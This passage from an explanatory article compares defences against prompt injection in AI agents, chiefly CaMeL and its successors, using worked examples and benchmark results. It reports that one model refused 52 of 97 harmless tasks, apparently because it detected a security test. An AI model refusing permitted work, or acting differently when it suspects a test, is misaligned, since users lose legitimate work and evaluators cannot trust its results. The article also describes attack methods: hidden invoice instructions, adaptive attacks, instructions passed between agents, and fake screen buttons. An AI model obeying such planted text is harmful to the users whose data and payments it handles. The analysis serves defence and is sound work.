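3. When a step requires someone to understand outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an amount or an address.
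4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tagged values against the organisation's policies and allows or refuses the action.

If Maria asks her assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice, the plan might look like this (an invented example):

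```
invoice = latest_invoice("timber supplier")
amount  = read("What is the total?", invoice)
account = read("Which bank account?", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions to email the price notes to a stranger. Even if these fool the second model, it can only return an amount and an account. The plan has no step that opens the notes or sends an email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

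This guarantee alone wouldn't stop the fraudster from supplying a false account number, because the plan takes the number from the invoice. The tags are for this second kind of attack. A company could allow payments only to accounts on its own list of suppliers. The interpreter would then block the payment because the account number's tag shows that it came from an email. It would also block payments to a real supplier's new account after a change of banks, until someone at the company had checked the account and added it to the list.

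Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL wouldn't stop Bob, because drafting a reply was always part of the plan and Bob can disguise the revenue figure to get past a policy. They are right if the company has set no policies, or if its policies look for sensitive words. But CaMeL's tags record where a value came from, whatever it looks like. If the draft used the revenue report, even a proposed date in it inherits the report's list of permitted readers, and a policy can block sending it to Bob. Such a policy would work much like participant-aware access control, except that it would apply when the reply is sent instead of before the model reads the report.

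### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks five models completed with and without CaMeL. They tested teams in which one agent delegates to others, and each agent ran CaMeL separately. The tasks came from AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial maintenance, and MultiAgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, messaging and travel. One of CaMeL's original designers is a co-author, so the evaluation was not independent.

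| Model | AssetOpsBench, without → with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

Fable 5's second pair of figures excludes tasks it refused, apparently because it detected a security test. It refused 52 of the 97 tasks, although none of them contained a planted instruction.

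Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose fewer points. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, losing only about 5 points, which could be chance. Fable 5 fits it less well, losing 21 points, about as many as the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company's current model was in the test.

Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary assistant can fetch another document if an email it opens turns out to require one, but under CaMeL it can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the agent that had requested it continued without detecting the mismatch.

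With CaMeL, the average success rate of planted instructions on MultiAgentDojo fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. But the test used fixed attacks, and GPT-Red, which adapts its attacks, could break GPT-5.5. A company that adopts CaMeL with a strong model gives up some usefulness mainly for protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a fixed test can't show how much that protection helps.

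Adaptive attacks test defences better than fixed ones do. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model revised its planted instructions based only on whether each attempt had succeeded. One classifier blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28% succeeded once the attacker adapted. Of the five defences that had seemed strong on that agent, only Progent, which limits the tools an agent can use for a given request, remained effective. Most of the ten defences tested either failed or made the agent much less useful.

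Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action, for example by asking an assistant to do whatever an email says. CaMeL handles these tasks worst, because nobody can write the plan without reading the email. A fixed plan therefore makes an assistant less useful partly by removing the freedom that attackers exploit.

### Where the guarantee runs out

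CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first agents safely handled the database's contents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Copilot's "Word worm" similarly relied on an outsider's text gaining trust when it reappeared in a colleague's report.

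Multi-CaMeL, a successor to earlier designs, separates each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving planner can't see the data. No attack in the test succeeded against it. It lowered AssetOpsBench scores by an additional 3.2 points on average, but on MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.2% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%.

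CaMeLoT, the successor to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so the agent may have to stop after doing most of a job. CaMeLoT maps every order the steps could happen in and searches the map for a forbidden path. One of its example rules forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks the rule, it shows the path to the planner, which can add the missing step. A company could use a similar rule to require a check of the bank account before every payment. The map simplifies repeated steps, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

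Plans are much harder to write for agents that use a screen, such as one signing in to a supplier's website. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare in advance for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such plans used about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for simpler office tasks, and that roughly half of their steps were for situations that didn't arise. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

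An attacker can also influence which branch of its plan an agent follows. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, a website can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this and tested extra checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what is on the screen. These checks reduce the risk but don't guarantee that an attack will fail, so security still depends partly on the models.

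The tags can also miss information that passes indirectly. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a takeover. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, even though it reveals something about the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) analyses such gaps mathematically and concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related Microsoft design, gives a sound guarantee for agents that can write any program. FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) plans one step at a time and can let the planner look at outside text when necessary, which makes it more flexible than designs that fix the plan in advance.

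A partial copy of CaMeL may provide very little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that type commands into a computer. That version still based its policies only on the user's request, but left out the interpreter and the separate reading model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. An adapted version of Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of four models without a measurable gain in security. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but a buyer should ask which parts of CaMeL a "CaMeL-style" product contains.

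### Limits on connectors

Companies can already set narrower limits without redesigning the assistant. OpenAI says the constraints in its workspace agents can restrict whom an agent can email or limit it to reading one particular Google document. A one-document limit would keep Maria's agent out of the price notes when it only needs the contract.

These constraints don't filter the data that comes back or track where it goes next. If Maria's agent may email only the supplier's domain, it can't send the price ceiling to a stranger. The supplier can still get it by hiding a request in an invoice, because the constraint checks the address but not the text's origin. CaMeL could check the origin using its tags. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar comparison with sandboxes, which can allow or forbid email but can't distinguish a genuine message from one that carries stolen data.

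| Design | What it blocks | What still passes | Measured loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Live browsing and other listed exits | False answers; apps that an administrator allows; exits missing from the list | None known |
| Link check | Automatic loading of addresses that aren't in the public index | Short secrets, through the choice of public pages; links the user opens despite a warning | None known |
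| Participant-aware access control | Files that someone in the exchange may not open | Leaks to people outside the exchange; files with the wrong permissions | None known |
| CaMeL without policies | Actions that aren't in the plan | False values; steering between branches; instructions passed between agents | 5 to 44 percentage points on AssetOpsBench; 7 to 40 on MultiAgentDojo |
| CaMeL for screens | Actions that aren't in the plan | Fake buttons and notices | At least 43% of leading models' performance |
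| Connector limits | Requests outside the rule | Planted text in the results; leaks to permitted recipients | None known |

Designs with no measured loss may still keep users from finishing tasks. Nobody has published how many tasks people abandon because of Lockdown Mode, or how often they switch it off to finish one. CaMeL looks worse for users partly because researchers have counted the tasks it fails. They tested it without policies, so a company that added them would probably complete fewer tasks and be better protected.

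None of these designs checks whether a supplier's claims are true. The rule that helps against the forged invoice compares its account number with the company's own records, and an ordinary payment system could enforce that rule without CaMeL. Hiding passwords and giving agents their own identities would not catch the false number.

How much users give up depends largely on how they phrase their requests. Maria originally asked her assistant to "deal with" the supplier's invoice, which left the action open, so the invoice itself could influence what the assistant did. She could instead ask it to pay the invoice if the amount matches the order and the account is on the supplier list, which the assistant can turn into a complete plan before it opens anything. She loses little by being that specific about a payment, but would lose much more if she had to be equally specific about a morning's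 unread mail. For that job, her company could let the assistant read and summarise messages but not send them.
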